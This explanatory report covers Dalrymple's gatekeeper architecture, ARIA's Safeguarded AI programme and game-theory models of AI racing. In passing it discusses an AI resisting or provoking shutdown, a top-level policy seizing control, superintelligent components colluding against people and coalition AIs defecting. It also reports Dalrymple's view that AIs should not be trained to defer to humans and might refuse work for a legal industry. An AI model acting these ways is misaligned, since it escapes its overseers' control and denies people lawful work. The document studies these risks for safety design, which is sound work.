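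Kolly and Segerie write that the top-level policy "can function almost like an AGI", meaning an AI with roughly human-level general abilities. In this architecture, the proof-checking happens before deployment, and the policy that passes then gives orders, whereas Rafy's grid checker never proposes anything.

### Three hypotheses

The plan needs an adequate world model, which is the subject of the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis. It also depends on three other claims.

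**The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis** concerns the specification. It holds that human survival would be very likely if an AI kept a certain set of measurable features near zero, that people can find and understand these features, and that an AI could feasibly keep them there. Kolly and Segerie relate Dalrymple's analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels without understanding anything about music.

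Dalrymple hoped to define most of these features as violations of boundaries, such as the boundary between a person's body and everything outside it. Cancer develops inside that boundary, so the system probably wouldn't treat it, but it could protect people from violence and pandemics. The specification would therefore cover only a few kinds of harm, but for everyone on Earth.

Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding a specification that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but they thought relying on one for decades could be risky. If a specification had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each week, the risk would be about 0.4% over four weeks but 65% over 20 years.

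**The Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis** holds that a verifier could prove that a policy's behaviour stays within useful limits, and could do so soon enough for the main AI developers to prefer this method. Kolly and Segerie note that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But for AI that learns to act, verification still worked only in simple environments.

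One commenter on the 2023 list argued that the model would have too many states to check. Dalrymple replied that a verifier can group the states and still produce valid limits in finite time, although the limits may be too loose to justify using the policy. Dalrymple didn't expect existing methods to scale well. A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post doubted that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe this way, and thought AI would need to do at least that much to be useful.

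The **Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis** is the claim that people can train AI to pursue a goal for a limited time without the AI trying to make its influence permanent. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this.

Dalrymple also expected that if any hypothesis was false, people would find out before deployment, so the project would fail without catastrophe. That is plausible for model checking, because a missing proof is obvious, but a bad specification is much harder to notice because a proof may still be found. In 2023, Dalrymple put the chance of the whole plan working in time at about 30%.

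### Bounds, a timer and a way back

Kolly and Segerie list five bounds that would ideally apply as well as a time limit:

- **Space:** An agent acts only within one part of its environment, such as a single laboratory.
- **Role:** It works at one level of abstraction. An agent that schedules vaccine deliveries deals only with routes and dates.
- **Complexity:** It leaves detailed perception and movement, such as steering a lorry through traffic, to agents with smaller roles.
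- **Influence:** Several policies have to agree before anything happens, like the triplicate systems on some aircraft.
- **Ambition:** It respects the boundaries of people and other existing entities.

Dalrymple wanted a shutdown timer because a shutdown button is hard to design. An AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the button if it expects to lose reward when they do, and a reason to get them to press it if it expects to gain. A timer shuts the AI down without anyone having to decide, so the AI has nobody to influence.

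The timer works through the AI's reward. Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 100 points for a task and loses 20,000 if it is still running at the deadline. An agent that is certain to shut down scores at least 0. One that fails to shut down with probability q scores at most 100 − 20,000q on average, which is below zero if q is more than 0.005. So if an agent can guarantee its shutdown, the best-scoring agent will fail to shut down at most 0.5% of the time. It also earns nothing from events after the deadline, so it has no reason of its own to plan for them.

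A ten-minute limit restrains an agent that folds laundry very well, because it could hardly take over the world in that time. The top-level policy needs much more time. If it has enough time and power to protect the world from dangerous AI, it probably also has enough to seize control of it. Even a short-lived agent might do lasting harm if someone with longer-term plans offered to help with its task in exchange for a favour.

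People could also reverse a deployment by deleting the top-level policy and repeating the earlier steps. Kolly and Segerie present this as a remedy for bugs, not for an AI with the wrong goals. Deleting the policy wouldn't remove any factories or satellites it had built.

### One guardian or a shared toolkit

The 2022 plan was meant to end the period of acute risk from AI. According to a footnote, during an initial fixed period the deployed system would be "building planetary-scale infrastructure" and would be responsible only for violations that its own actions caused. This implies that it would later have to keep the features near zero whoever caused the violations.

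A system that only has to avoid causing a pandemic can ignore a terrorist's laboratory, but one that has to prevent pandemics must do something about it. The gate's specification would therefore include a planned expansion of its own scope at the end of the building period.

The plan can be read as a proposal for a temporary worldwide guardian. The 2023 list calls for effectively global limits on computing power and the monitoring needed to enforce them. When a commenter asked whether the system would ban all powerful AI that human experts hadn't approved, Dalrymple said yes. Dalrymple also called the system a stopgap while researchers worked on AI that people could trust more fully.

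The plan can also be read as a toolkit for many powers to check one another's systems. Dalrymple said controlling dangerous AI would not require a world government, although countries would have to negotiate its aims. Each party could contribute its own world model and specification. Kolly and Segerie quote Dalrymple comparing the project to the International Space Station, because different companies and countries would be good at different parts of it.

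The texts from 2022 and 2023 mostly describe a guardian that many powers would own and instruct together, with a single approved policy acting for all of them. The toolkit reading better fits Drexler's model and Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, in which each application has its own gate. A guardian could stop a country outside the coalition from running a powerful AI, while a rival with a toolkit could only refuse to trust that AI.

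### The case for a stable balance, and four objections

Suppose two rival powers each fear that the other's AI has secret orders to attack. With a shared world model and proof checker, each could verify a certificate for the other's policy. They would still need inspections to confirm that the certified policy was the one running.

Bargaining gives both powers a reason to take part, since the chosen plan should leave each better off than it would be without superintelligence. Racing also becomes less attractive if leaders believe that even the winner would face a real chance of catastrophe. Dalrymple's argument, in Kolly and Segerie's appendix, depends on that belief. If leaders came to believe that their own AI was safe, they might prefer to race.

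Critics also worried that the separate components might work together against people. The safety researcher Nate Soares is credited with the objection that splitting an AI into services either leaves out the important part of intelligence or leaves one service with "a whole alignment problem". In a reply collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler said that his argument doesn't assume limited intelligence, and that people can readily avoid collusion even among superintelligent systems.

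Dalrymple mostly agreed but thought preventing collusion would take careful design and many systems, because two superintelligent systems on their own probably would collude. The verifier also helps, since an AI that can only suggest where to look for a proof has little opportunity to coordinate with others. That protects the proof-checking much better than the modelling, where colluding AIs could leave the same danger out of every draft.

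The method would also delay AI development and require more computing power. Kolly and Segerie thought major AI companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. One commenter on Drexler's post estimated that checking each answer against other models would take 10 to 20 times as much computing power, but said this could be worthwhile for companies that are held responsible for an AI's mistakes. The goal in Dalrymple's roadmap was to have an international consortium by 2029, early enough that joining wouldn't feel like a slowdown to people who wanted rapid progress.

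**Bargaining raises political problems that a solver can't settle.** Kolly and Segerie ask whether the parties should be countries, religions, companies or generations, and how much weight each should get. Dalrymple suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives, and accepted that the plan would need a substantive answer to these questions.

A commenter on the 2023 list pointed out that some people believe heretics deserve to suffer, and that a solver that took their wishes into account might choose a plan that hurts others. Dalrymple replied that the solver would reject any plan that left the heretics worse off than they would be without superintelligence. The commenter answered that there might then be no acceptable plan. If two people each object to any improvement in the lives of those they consider heretics, and everyone is a heretic to one of them, then any plan that helps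 anybody makes one of the two worse off. The simplest solution is to ignore such wishes, but then someone has to decide which wishes count before the bargaining starts.

**A temporary guardian could become permanent.** The 2022 plan suggests a limit of "some number of decades" for the top-level policy, but Kolly and Segerie, whose account Dalrymple proofread, give a week as an example. The coalition would set a longer limit to allow time for research on more trustworthy AI. If that research took longer than expected, the obvious response would be to extend the limit. Even a one-week policy could last indefinitely if the coalition kept renewing it.

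The timer gives the AI no reason to seek an extension, and the stakeholders would review any new deployment. But people who benefit from the guardian could still want to extend its use. A majority that liked the guardian's current aims could keep renewing it, and after a few years the world might depend too heavily on its infrastructure to switch it off. Requiring more votes for each renewal than for the last would help, provided the majority couldn't change that rule.

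### Dalrymple's change of view in 2026

In January 2026, the dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* described Dalrymple's growing hope that some AI systems were already aligned enough for people to work with them. Dalrymple left ARIA that spring. In a July interview for *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said all the earlier work had assumed that researchers would develop a safe method and that international coordination would then make every major player use it or an equivalent. Dalrymple no longer thought this politically feasible.

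One reason was China's effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers use to make the most advanced chips. If Chinese leaders believe it could succeed, they have less reason to accept a slowdown. The other reason was that AI alignment had gone better than Dalrymple expected. Governments and companies now worry less about losing control of their own AI than about a rival secretly getting ahead, so the race is "kind of past the point of no return", though a serious accident could still change that.

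Dalrymple left open some cooperation between the United States and China. They could agree to keep their most capable models behind safeguards against misuse, because the agreement would still let both race in military and economic uses.

Dalrymple also still considered the technical approach sound for problems with a single correct answer. For example, people who wanted a contained superintelligence to design a protective mask would first set the cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the most uniform curvature, until only one design qualified. Dalrymple estimated that such tasks generate 5% to 12% of GDP.

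The new plan accepts that some AI systems will go rogue and relies on there being many good ones. Formal methods would let the good systems prove things to each other and form a defensive coalition. The coalition could also build verified operating systems and other secure software. Dalrymple suggested between five and 31 centres of power, arguing that the United Nations has too many members to agree on changes and that a dictatorship has too few centres of power. The range came from an analysis Dalrymple had done years earlier and no longer remembered in detail.

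Having many members is supposed to protect the coalition if some of them defect. Dalrymple gave the example of 20 AIs that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of defecting on any day. If they defect independently, one will defect about every 50 days, but the chance of a majority defecting on the same day is less than one in a billion billion billion. If a shared flaw in training makes all 20 defect together, the whole coalition will defect about once every three years. Dalrymple therefore wanted members to have different instructions and preferably different underlying models.

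Companies would join the coalition because their agents could trade profitably with other members, but Dalrymple admitted he had no clear account of how it would start. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* lists the concentration of economic power among the questions Drexler's work leaves underexplored, and that concentration is a problem for this plan too. Dalrymple described the potential members as the buyers of AI, weighted by wealth, and put the chance of a somewhat dystopian concentration of power at 20% to 30%.

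The larger change is in how much to trust AI. The 2022 architecture let people use AI without trusting it and left the final decision to human stakeholders. In the interview, Dalrymple said that AI systems were already better than the average person at judging whether they should do something, and opposed training them to defer to humans. Much of the evidence came from Dalrymple's own long conversations with the models, and Dalrymple warned listeners not to become equally confident because of it.

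A coalition like this would have no formal veto over anyone outside it, but it could refuse to help them. Dalrymple thought it should probably refuse to work for the meat industry but shouldn't try to shut the industry down. If most business software came from the coalition's agents, that refusal could seriously damage a legal industry without any government having voted for it.

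## ARIA's route from one domain to many

The open agency architecture needed governments to agree on one system for the whole world. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA proposed a more gradual route, which was to build one working gatekeeper in one field and rely on its success to persuade everyone else. Between November 2025 and May 2026, ARIA abandoned most of that route before anyone had tested it.

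### From one gate to an agreement among powers

Dalrymple's plan had four steps:

1. A team shows that AI behind a gate can beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.
2. Scientists around the world come to agree that this is a practical way to get superhuman results from AI safely.
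3. Organisations adopt gates wherever an AI's mistakes would be dangerous or expensive.
4. The leading powers agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

Dalrymple's hope for a "viable, universal solution" belongs to the first three steps, and the "global assurance mechanism" belongs to the fourth. ARIA (2025) also expected that a proof of concept would encourage other researchers to replicate the results and scale them up in many fields around the world.

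Dalrymple gave each area of work an objection to disprove. The tooling teams had to show that experts who aren't mathematicians could write down what safety means in a real system. The machine-learning team had to train a controller that had proven limits on risk and still outperformed uncertified ones, at least in simulation. The applications teams had to get an organisation to keep a gated system in everyday use, to answer sceptics who expected everyone to buy ordinary AI instead. Dalrymple thought success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile, which was sensible because long plans often fail partway. If a plan has four steps, and each has a 70% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of completing them all is only 24%.

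Until the final agreement, each gate could have its own owner and a limited remit. A company would adopt a gate to use AI for work that unreliable AI couldn't do, and could leave its other software alone. Dalrymple expected the commercial benefits to come in fields where reliability matters more than it does in "entertainment, media, advertising, and sales". But if superhuman AI could run only inside systems with guarantees, even an advertising company would need a gate or have to do without superhuman AI. Voluntary adoption can't produce that rule, because the rule also binds everyone who chose not to adopt a gate.

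Based on a simple model of each side's payoffs, Dalrymple thought the powers could rationally agree to this if the research took less than 15 years and gated AI delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value in the meantime. They would also need inspections, since a certificate can't show that a rival isn't running another AI elsewhere.

### What a success on the grid would show about other fields

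If a gated AI ran Britain's grid for a year, at lower cost and with fewer faults than before, sceptics could no longer call the method impossible. They could still fairly object that Dalrymple's criteria for early applications favoured fields that scientists already understand. Dalrymple also wanted problems that come in many sizes, from trivial to barely solvable. Such problems would test whether the method works on bigger grids, but not whether it works in other fields.

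Dalrymple's list of possible demonstrations included clinical trials. Engineers can model a power line because they have measured many of them, but researchers starting a trial don't yet know what the drug does, so the world model would have to allow for every plausible effect. If the chance of a serious reaction could be anywhere from zero to 20%, a verifier couldn't prove that treating 100 patients at once would seriously harm fewer than five, because at the highest rate it would harm about 20.

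A more cautious plan would be easier to certify. If doctors treat one patient at a time, wait long enough for any reaction to appear, and stop after the second serious one, the drug can't seriously harm more than two people. This guarantee comes from the trial's design and requires very little knowledge of the drug. A year of good results on the grid would be almost no evidence of how many useful trials could meet such strict conditions.

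Supply chains have a different problem because many independent buyers compete for the same medicine, whereas one operator balances a grid. Suppose ten hospital groups each use one crate of a drug a day, and the country has 400 crates, enough for 40 days. Each group installs a gate whose specification requires 60 days' stock. Six groups meet it, leaving 40 crates for the other four, enough for only ten days. All six certificates are valid, even though this stockpiling has left four groups close to running out. A grid trial wouldn't reveal this problem if a single specification covered all the customers.

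A second success in a very different field would therefore be more persuasive than a second success with a grid. Dalrymple's plan allowed for this. It called for a larger number of small early projects, then two to four full teams, each working on a different application.

### What the next field could reuse

Engineers who had built a gate for a grid could reuse some of its parts for hospital supplies:

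| Part | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Modelling language | Nothing, if it can already express stock levels and delivery times |
| Proof checker | Nothing |
| Software for writing and auditing models | Some screens, since pharmacists and grid engineers look for different mistakes |
| World model | Almost everything, apart from shared pieces such as weather |
| Specification | Everything |
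| Consent of the people affected | Everything |

Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the modelling language to the theory behind SQL, a language for querying databases. Banks, hospitals and airlines use SQL, but the people who maintain it can't block a payment or cancel a flight. A shared language for gates could spread as widely and still leave every decision with each gate's owner. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a single definition of the language, about as long as a dissertation.

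AI could greatly reduce the work of writing new world models, but consent is harder to speed up. Patients whom a specification puts last in the queue for a scarce drug have no reason to accept it just because electricity customers once accepted a limit on power lines. Ammann lists obtaining consent among the programme's open problems, along with how to combine people's preferences when nobody knows them fully. The tools can therefore reasonably be called "universal", but each new gate would need its own political process.

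### What the funded projects produced

ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to about ten applications teams and planned a second phase of £8.4 million roughly a year later. By April 2025 there were nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford led two of the projects. One aimed to use probabilistic models and a verification program called PRISM to provide guarantees for AI that automates business processes.

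The other was SAGEflex, the project on coordinating large numbers of small devices on the grid. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page gives its scheduled dates as 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026. The team also planned to make its software platform work with ARIA's gatekeeper, according to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*.

SAGEflex produced the clearest measurements. In *GradMAP*, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) trained 1,000 AI agents to run batteries, heat pumps and small generators in simulated homes on a standard electricity test network. Each agent has its own neural network and uses only information from its own home. During training, a model of the electricity network calculates how far the agents' combined choices push voltages outside their limits, and how changing each home's power would reduce these violations. The training program uses the results to adjust the agents. These calculations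 are slow, so the program reuses each one for several small adjustments.

Training took 15 minutes on a single workstation graphics card, three to five times faster than comparable methods that also used the network model. On data they hadn't trained on, the agents' operating costs and violations of the network's limits were both among the lowest of the methods tested.

This is good evidence that AI can coordinate many devices cheaply, but Zhou and colleagues measured the violations without proving a bound on them. They had two of a gatekeeper's three parts, a model of the network and a list of limits, but no verifier.

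A verifier could be awkward to add, because a gate that checked the agents' combined actions in real time would need data from all 1,000 homes, and the researchers designed the method so that the agents wouldn't have to communicate. The operator could instead certify all 1,000 policies together before using them. But the certificate might no longer apply when a household bought a bigger battery, so the operator might want households to get approval first, which would extend the gate's authority to equipment in people's homes.

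Another team, led by the start-up HASH, worked on pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified the most promising uses for gated AI. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA's programme page gives no figures for money saved or shortages avoided, and as of November 2026 it listed no gatekeeper in live use from any of the projects.

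### Why ARIA changed course

In the summer of 2025, Dalrymple's public example was still the power grid. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) used the Iberian blackout to argue that grids need mathematical guarantees of safety. Five months later, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning area. It had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for work expected to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

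In an ARIA interview that November, Dalrymple said the programme would probably not have given the money to any of the applicants. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than before, because Dalrymple now expected many of the capabilities it would have built to arrive soon anyway.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications in physical infrastructure, though it let existing projects finish. Those applications were meant to show a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. But ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved one of the programme's hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

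Nobody ran the large demonstration that would have tested gatekeepers, so these decisions don't show that gatekeepers fail. ARIA's reasons have opposite implications for how far gates could spread. If ordinary AI models can write world models and find proofs, each gate becomes cheaper to build, and more companies may want one. But if dangerous AI is openly available, an agreement among the leading powers would no longer be enough to keep it behind gates. Faster progress also leaves less time to complete the four steps in order.

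In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million to tooling. Ammann now considered timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow less likely, and chose to concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme will seek influence in three ways. It will produce verified systems that real users can evaluate, release open-source tools that others can build on after it ends in late 2027, and try to change what engineers, regulators and standards bodies believe is achievable. Changing those beliefs is the closest remaining equivalent to the scientific consensus Dalrymple wanted, but the plan doesn't depend on an agreement among powers.

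Cancelling the machine-learning area also removed the part of the programme with the strongest central control. Dalrymple had wanted the non-profit to keep its methods secure because they could help prevent accidents but could also help people misuse AI. A diverse board would have decided which models and code to release, and could have refused access to some of the most powerful parts of the gatekeeper workflow. The programme's remaining tools are open-source or permissively licensed by default, so people can use them without a board's approval.

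### Security software first

In a May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA offered £20 million for AI-assisted work on security software with machine-checked proofs. By November, it was backing eight projects with £22 million. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The call set out an eight-week cycle in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The independent team can look for threats that the specification left out. ARIA describes adoption by infrastructure operators and similar users as the programme's "ultimate test of success".

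Security software is a good place to start because a purely technical attack consists of sending bits to a machine. Engineers can therefore, in principle, describe everything an attacker might do without modelling customers or the weather. ARIA leaves out attacks that rely on deceiving people, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical access to signals from the hardware. It estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

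These advantages make an early success more likely, but also less informative about gatekeepers. A verified firewall could guarantee that a substation accepts commands only from the control room, but it couldn't show whether one of those commands would overload a line. Success would provide good evidence about how well AI can find proofs and people can audit specifications, but little about world models that include uncertain forecasts or about limits on the probability of harm.

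Ammann wants to move into energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. A call that late would leave very little time for a full demonstration on a grid before the programme ends.

### Components that refuse on their owners' behalf

One of the example targets in ARIA's call is a control system for networks that use WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between computers. The control system sends each device a list of the others it may connect to. If an engineer leaves an electricity company, the system has to remove the engineer's laptop from every other device's list. The proof would have to show that no sequence of registrations, key changes and removals could leave the laptop with access. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company issues identities correctly.

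This component would itself be a gate, because it refuses connections. But each installation would cover only one network, and the company that owned it would write the access policy. However many companies installed the component, ARIA would gain no standing power to block their actions, and any of them could switch to another product.

ARIA's 2026 letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asks whether such tools could support a "Y2K-scale effort" to protect critical systems. Before the year 2000, organisations around the world corrected software that might have misread the new date. The work reached much of the global economy without creating an authority that could veto what people did with their computers.

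Widespread adoption could still concentrate influence, particularly since ARIA is looking for components at choke points that protect many other systems. If most electricity companies got their access software from one developer, an update that blocked a type of AI agent by default could take effect across the industry overnight. ARIA requires its teams to publish all specifications and proofs, which would help outsiders notice such a change and help competitors offer an alternative. But the teams own the software itself, so customers who objected might have to wait for a competing product.

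Ammann also wants proofs to be portable, so that a regulator, for example, could accept a supplier's safety case. That would help verified components spread, because a supplier could use the same proof with many customers. Regulators could also require the proof more easily, and a component that companies had adopted by choice could then become a condition of staying in business.

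## The cost of gated AI and the case for making it compulsory

A company has good reason to install a gatekeeper if it costs less than the accidents it prevents. That reason is weaker when most of the harm would fall on other people, or when a rival could win the market by running its AI without a gate. Governments might then have to make gates compulsory. Dalrymple's 2024 plan included a small mathematical model of this problem, which shows when two rivals could rely on each other's promises and when they would need enforcement.

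### What a gate costs

ARIA's projects have yet to put a gatekeeper into live use, so the available measurements concern separate parts of one.

Engineers have to build the world model and write the specification before a gate can approve anything. The seL4 operating-system core needed about 19 lines of proof for every line of code. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, but it has also created more to check. Ammann writes that AI agents now produce more software in an hour than human teams once did in months, and that verification hasn't kept up.

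The delay depends on how much the gate has to prove, and can range from milliseconds for checking a robot's next plan to hours for a proof about a circuit. A grid operator who revised the schedule every five minutes could use only quick checks, unless a slower proof had covered the AI's whole policy in advance.

A gate also refuses some good actions. In Heck and colleagues' drone simulation, one shield allowed 66% of choices and a stricter one allowed 21%. The share of actions a gate refuses can therefore depend as much on its design as on the danger of the task.

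Finally, the AI may have to give up its best plan for one that is easier to prove safe. This loss is hard to measure, and a gate can improve performance instead. On the smallest Pac-Man board, for example, Jansen and colleagues' shield helped the program win far more often.

The total cost also depends on what the gated AI is compared with. Ammann expects verified AI to work in areas where a human now has to check every step, and a gate could save money there. A gated AI will usually cost more than an AI that nobody checks.

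Suppose an unchecked AI would save a grid operator £100,000 a day. Suppose also that the gate approves a schedule on 70% of days, and that schedules easy enough to certify save 80% as much as the AI's best ones. The gated AI would then save £56,000 a day on average, or 56% as much as the unchecked AI. If gates could cover only a tenth of the valuable uses of AI and did equally well in each, gated AI would earn 5.6% of what unchecked AI could.

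A perfect gate that refused nothing and lost nothing would raise that figure to 10%. Doubling the number of uses gates could cover would raise it to 11.2%, even if the gates got no better. Anyone who wants gated AI to compete with unchecked AI therefore has a strong economic reason to extend gates into more fields.

### A race between two developers

The model, from an appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), has two players, such as rival countries, racing to build superhuman AI. Each can keep its AI behind gates until researchers learn how to release it safely, or race ahead without gates.

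A player who wins the race without gates and without an accident gets 1, and the loser gets a fraction β of that. An accident leaves both players with 0, whoever causes it. A successful gated design is worth α to the winner and almost as much to the loser, because it is supposed to serve both.

The gated period lasts T years, during which gated AI earns a share α0 of what unchecked AI would have earned. After that, it earns the full amount. Dalrymple discounted future earnings by the US interest rate of the time, 5.33%, so each year's earnings count for γ = 1/1.0533 as much as the previous year's. The value of gated AI is then:

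α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

With these assumptions, γ^T is the share of all future value that arrives after the gates come off. For T = 10, it is about 59.5%. If gated AI earns 16.9% of the other 40.5%, that adds 6.8%, which gives the 66% that the thesis reports. The formula gives very different results for the other cases in the thesis:

| Case | T | α0 | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
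| The edge of the programme's stated target | 15 years | 5% | 49% |
| What people would believe after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
| The reality after a successful programme | 10 years | 16.9% | 66% |

The thesis is inconsistent about α0 in the last case. The main calculation uses 16.9%, a caption uses 16.6%, and the description of a chart in Dalrymple's later version gives 20%. The difference hardly matters, since all three values give an α between 66% and 68%.

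Let s be the probability of an accident with gates and m the probability without them. The thesis sets s at 0.6%, m at 50% and β at 10%. It also gives a gated player a 5% chance of beating an ungated one. If we ignore that small chance, each player's expected value is:

| | Rival uses gates | Rival races without gates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses gates** | (1 − s)α = 0.66 | (1 − m)β = 0.05 |
| **Player races without gates** | 1 − m = 0.50 | (1 − m)(1 + β)/2 = 0.275 |

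The last entry is an average because two ungated players each win half the time. With the 5% chance included, the thesis gets 0.66, 0.08, 0.51 and 0.28.

If the rival races, the player should race too, because (1 + β)/2 is larger than β whenever the loser gets less than the winner. Racing by both players is therefore always a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither would gain by changing course alone. If the rival uses gates, the best response depends on α, and there are three possibilities:

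- **Stag hunt:** (1 − s)α is greater than 1 − m. Each player prefers gates as long as the other uses them, so mutual gating is an equilibrium too. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. With the thesis's numbers, α must be above 50.3%.
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** (1 − s)α is below 1 − m but above (1 − m)(1 + β)/2. Both players would be better off if both used gates, but each would do better still by racing against a gated rival. This happens when α is between 27.7% and 50.3%.
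- **Deadlock:** (1 − s)α is below (1 − m)(1 + β)/2. Both players prefer a race to mutual gating, even if someone could guarantee that neither would cheat.

The beliefs of 2024 therefore put the players in deadlock, and a successful programme was supposed to move them to a stag hunt. Dalrymple's target was a gated period of less than 15 years, with gated AI earning more than 5%. This falls slightly short of guaranteeing a stag hunt, since 49% is still in the prisoner's dilemma. To guarantee one, the gated period could last about 14 years at most if gated AI earned 5%, or gated AI would have to earn about 8% if the period lasted 15 years.

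In this model, the length of the gated period matters much more than what gated AI earns during it. If the period lasted less than 13 years, mutual gating would be an equilibrium even if gated AI earned nothing, because an even chance of losing everything is worse than waiting that long.

The 5% chance matters only when racing is extremely dangerous. In the ten-year case, if m were above about 93%, a player would do better to use gates even if its rival raced.

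### When a promise is enough

In a stag hunt, each player needs assurance that the other will use gates. In the ten-year case, a player should choose gates if it thinks its rival is more than about 59% likely to do so. In the 13-year case, where gates have a smaller advantage, the threshold rises to 86%. Inspections and shared certificates could provide that assurance without either player needing to punish the other.

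*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the real race may have this structure, and compares it to a nuclear standoff. If the opponent stays peaceful, staying peaceful is worth 0 and striking is worth −2, because the opponent retaliates. If the opponent strikes, striking is worth −4 and holding back is worth −5. Each side therefore prefers peace if it can trust the other to keep it, and otherwise prefers to strike.

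Assurance that a rival is using gates doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. It gives a player an even better reason to race, because the player can expect to win. Only a penalty, or something that makes racing impossible, can keep both players to the agreement. In the case with 15 years and 5%, racing against a gated rival is worth 0.500 and mutual gating is worth 0.483, so an expected penalty of 0.017 would be enough to offset the gain from racing. The game would then be a stag hunt, in which the players would still need to trust each other.

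### The same game in 2026

The assumption that has held up worst is the 50% chance of an accident. Dalrymple chose it as the "minimally confident" figure for two possible outcomes, not as an estimate based on evidence. In July 2026, he told The Cognitive Revolution that coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but that they don't. By then, his own estimate of the chance of doom was about 5%, including causes such as war and engineered diseases.

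Even if the programme had fully succeeded, with α at 66%, mutual gating would be an equilibrium only if the players estimated m at more than about 34%. If they estimated it at 5%, racing against a gated rival would be worth 0.95, mutual gating 0.66 and mutual racing 0.52. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, and removing the temptation to race would take an expected penalty of 0.29. If cheats had an even chance of escaping detection, the penalty would have to take away 58% of everything they could hope to win. A country that had just won a race to superhuman AI might be able to refuse to accept the penalty.

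The politics Dalrymple described were closer to deadlock. He said that some companies and governments would be "happier racing than if everyone were magically to slow down". The model can produce this result if we drop the assumption that both players expect an equal chance of winning. Suppose each believes it has an 80% chance, which can't be true of both, and that m is 5%. Each then values a race at 0.78 and mutual gating at only 0.66, so both would reject even an unbreakable agreement to gate.

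The US interest rate has also changed since 2024. The Federal Reserve kept its target at 3.75% to 4% in October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026). At 3.875%, the case with 15 years and 5% gives an α of 59% instead of 49%. If m is still 50%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, although nothing about AI or its dangers is different. Under the pessimistic beliefs of 2024, the game would also change, from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends too much on a central bank's decisions to be a good basis for a treaty.

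The model may overstate how much gated players give up. It assumes that unchecked AI earns its full value from the first year, but *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI affects the economy only as people turn it into applications and those spread through industries. Suppose the value of unchecked AI grew steadily from zero to its full level over 20 years, and gated players could catch up after ten. Less of the total value would come in those ten years, so α would be 88%, and mutual gating would be an equilibrium if m were above about 13%. That threshold is much lower than 34%, but still too high for leaders who put the risk at 5%.

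A third developer outside the agreement would make gating less attractive. With the thesis's original numbers, mutual gating is worth 0.66 to each main player and racing is worth 0.50. If an outsider had a 30% chance of winning when both players used gates, but only a 5% chance when one of them raced, mutual gating would be worth about 0.48 to each, almost exactly the same as racing. The spread of dangerous AI that anyone can download therefore weakens an agreement between two powers even if both keep their word.

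In 2022, Dalrymple expected the research to take five to ten years, which would mean finishing between 2027 and 2032. But in the July interview, he said the method would already have to be ready to keep extremely dangerous AI from being deployed. The formula can't represent this problem because it assumes that both players can still choose gates before either has such an AI.

### Making proofs compulsory

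If the game is a prisoner's dilemma, enforcement has to stop a player before that player wins. Several researchers have proposed building that enforcement into the computers that run AI.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable superhuman AI. Their proposal includes programs that carry proofs of their own compliance and hardware that won't run a program without one. If all powerful computers worked this way, an AI without a proof could not run on any of them, and nobody would need to catch and punish its developer afterwards.

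A compulsory proof could cover just one property of an AI. *Keep The Future Human*, which sets out the same idea alongside limits on computing power, gives the example of proving that a human can shut a program down. People can already write such proofs for short programs with simple properties, and better tools might allow proofs about the software wrapped around an AI, or even the AI itself. A law requiring a provable off switch would apply to every powerful AI but leave most of its decisions alone, while a law requiring proof that each action was harmless would need a world model for every use.

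The most detailed hardware proposal is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which ARIA commissioned from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Ammann and Dalrymple. It proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read what passes in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the enclosure erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

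The guarantee processor can make signed statements about the AI chip's work without revealing the details. For example, a country could prove that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power while keeping the exact amount and the design secret. This would suit a stag hunt, in which players need only assurance that the others will cooperate.

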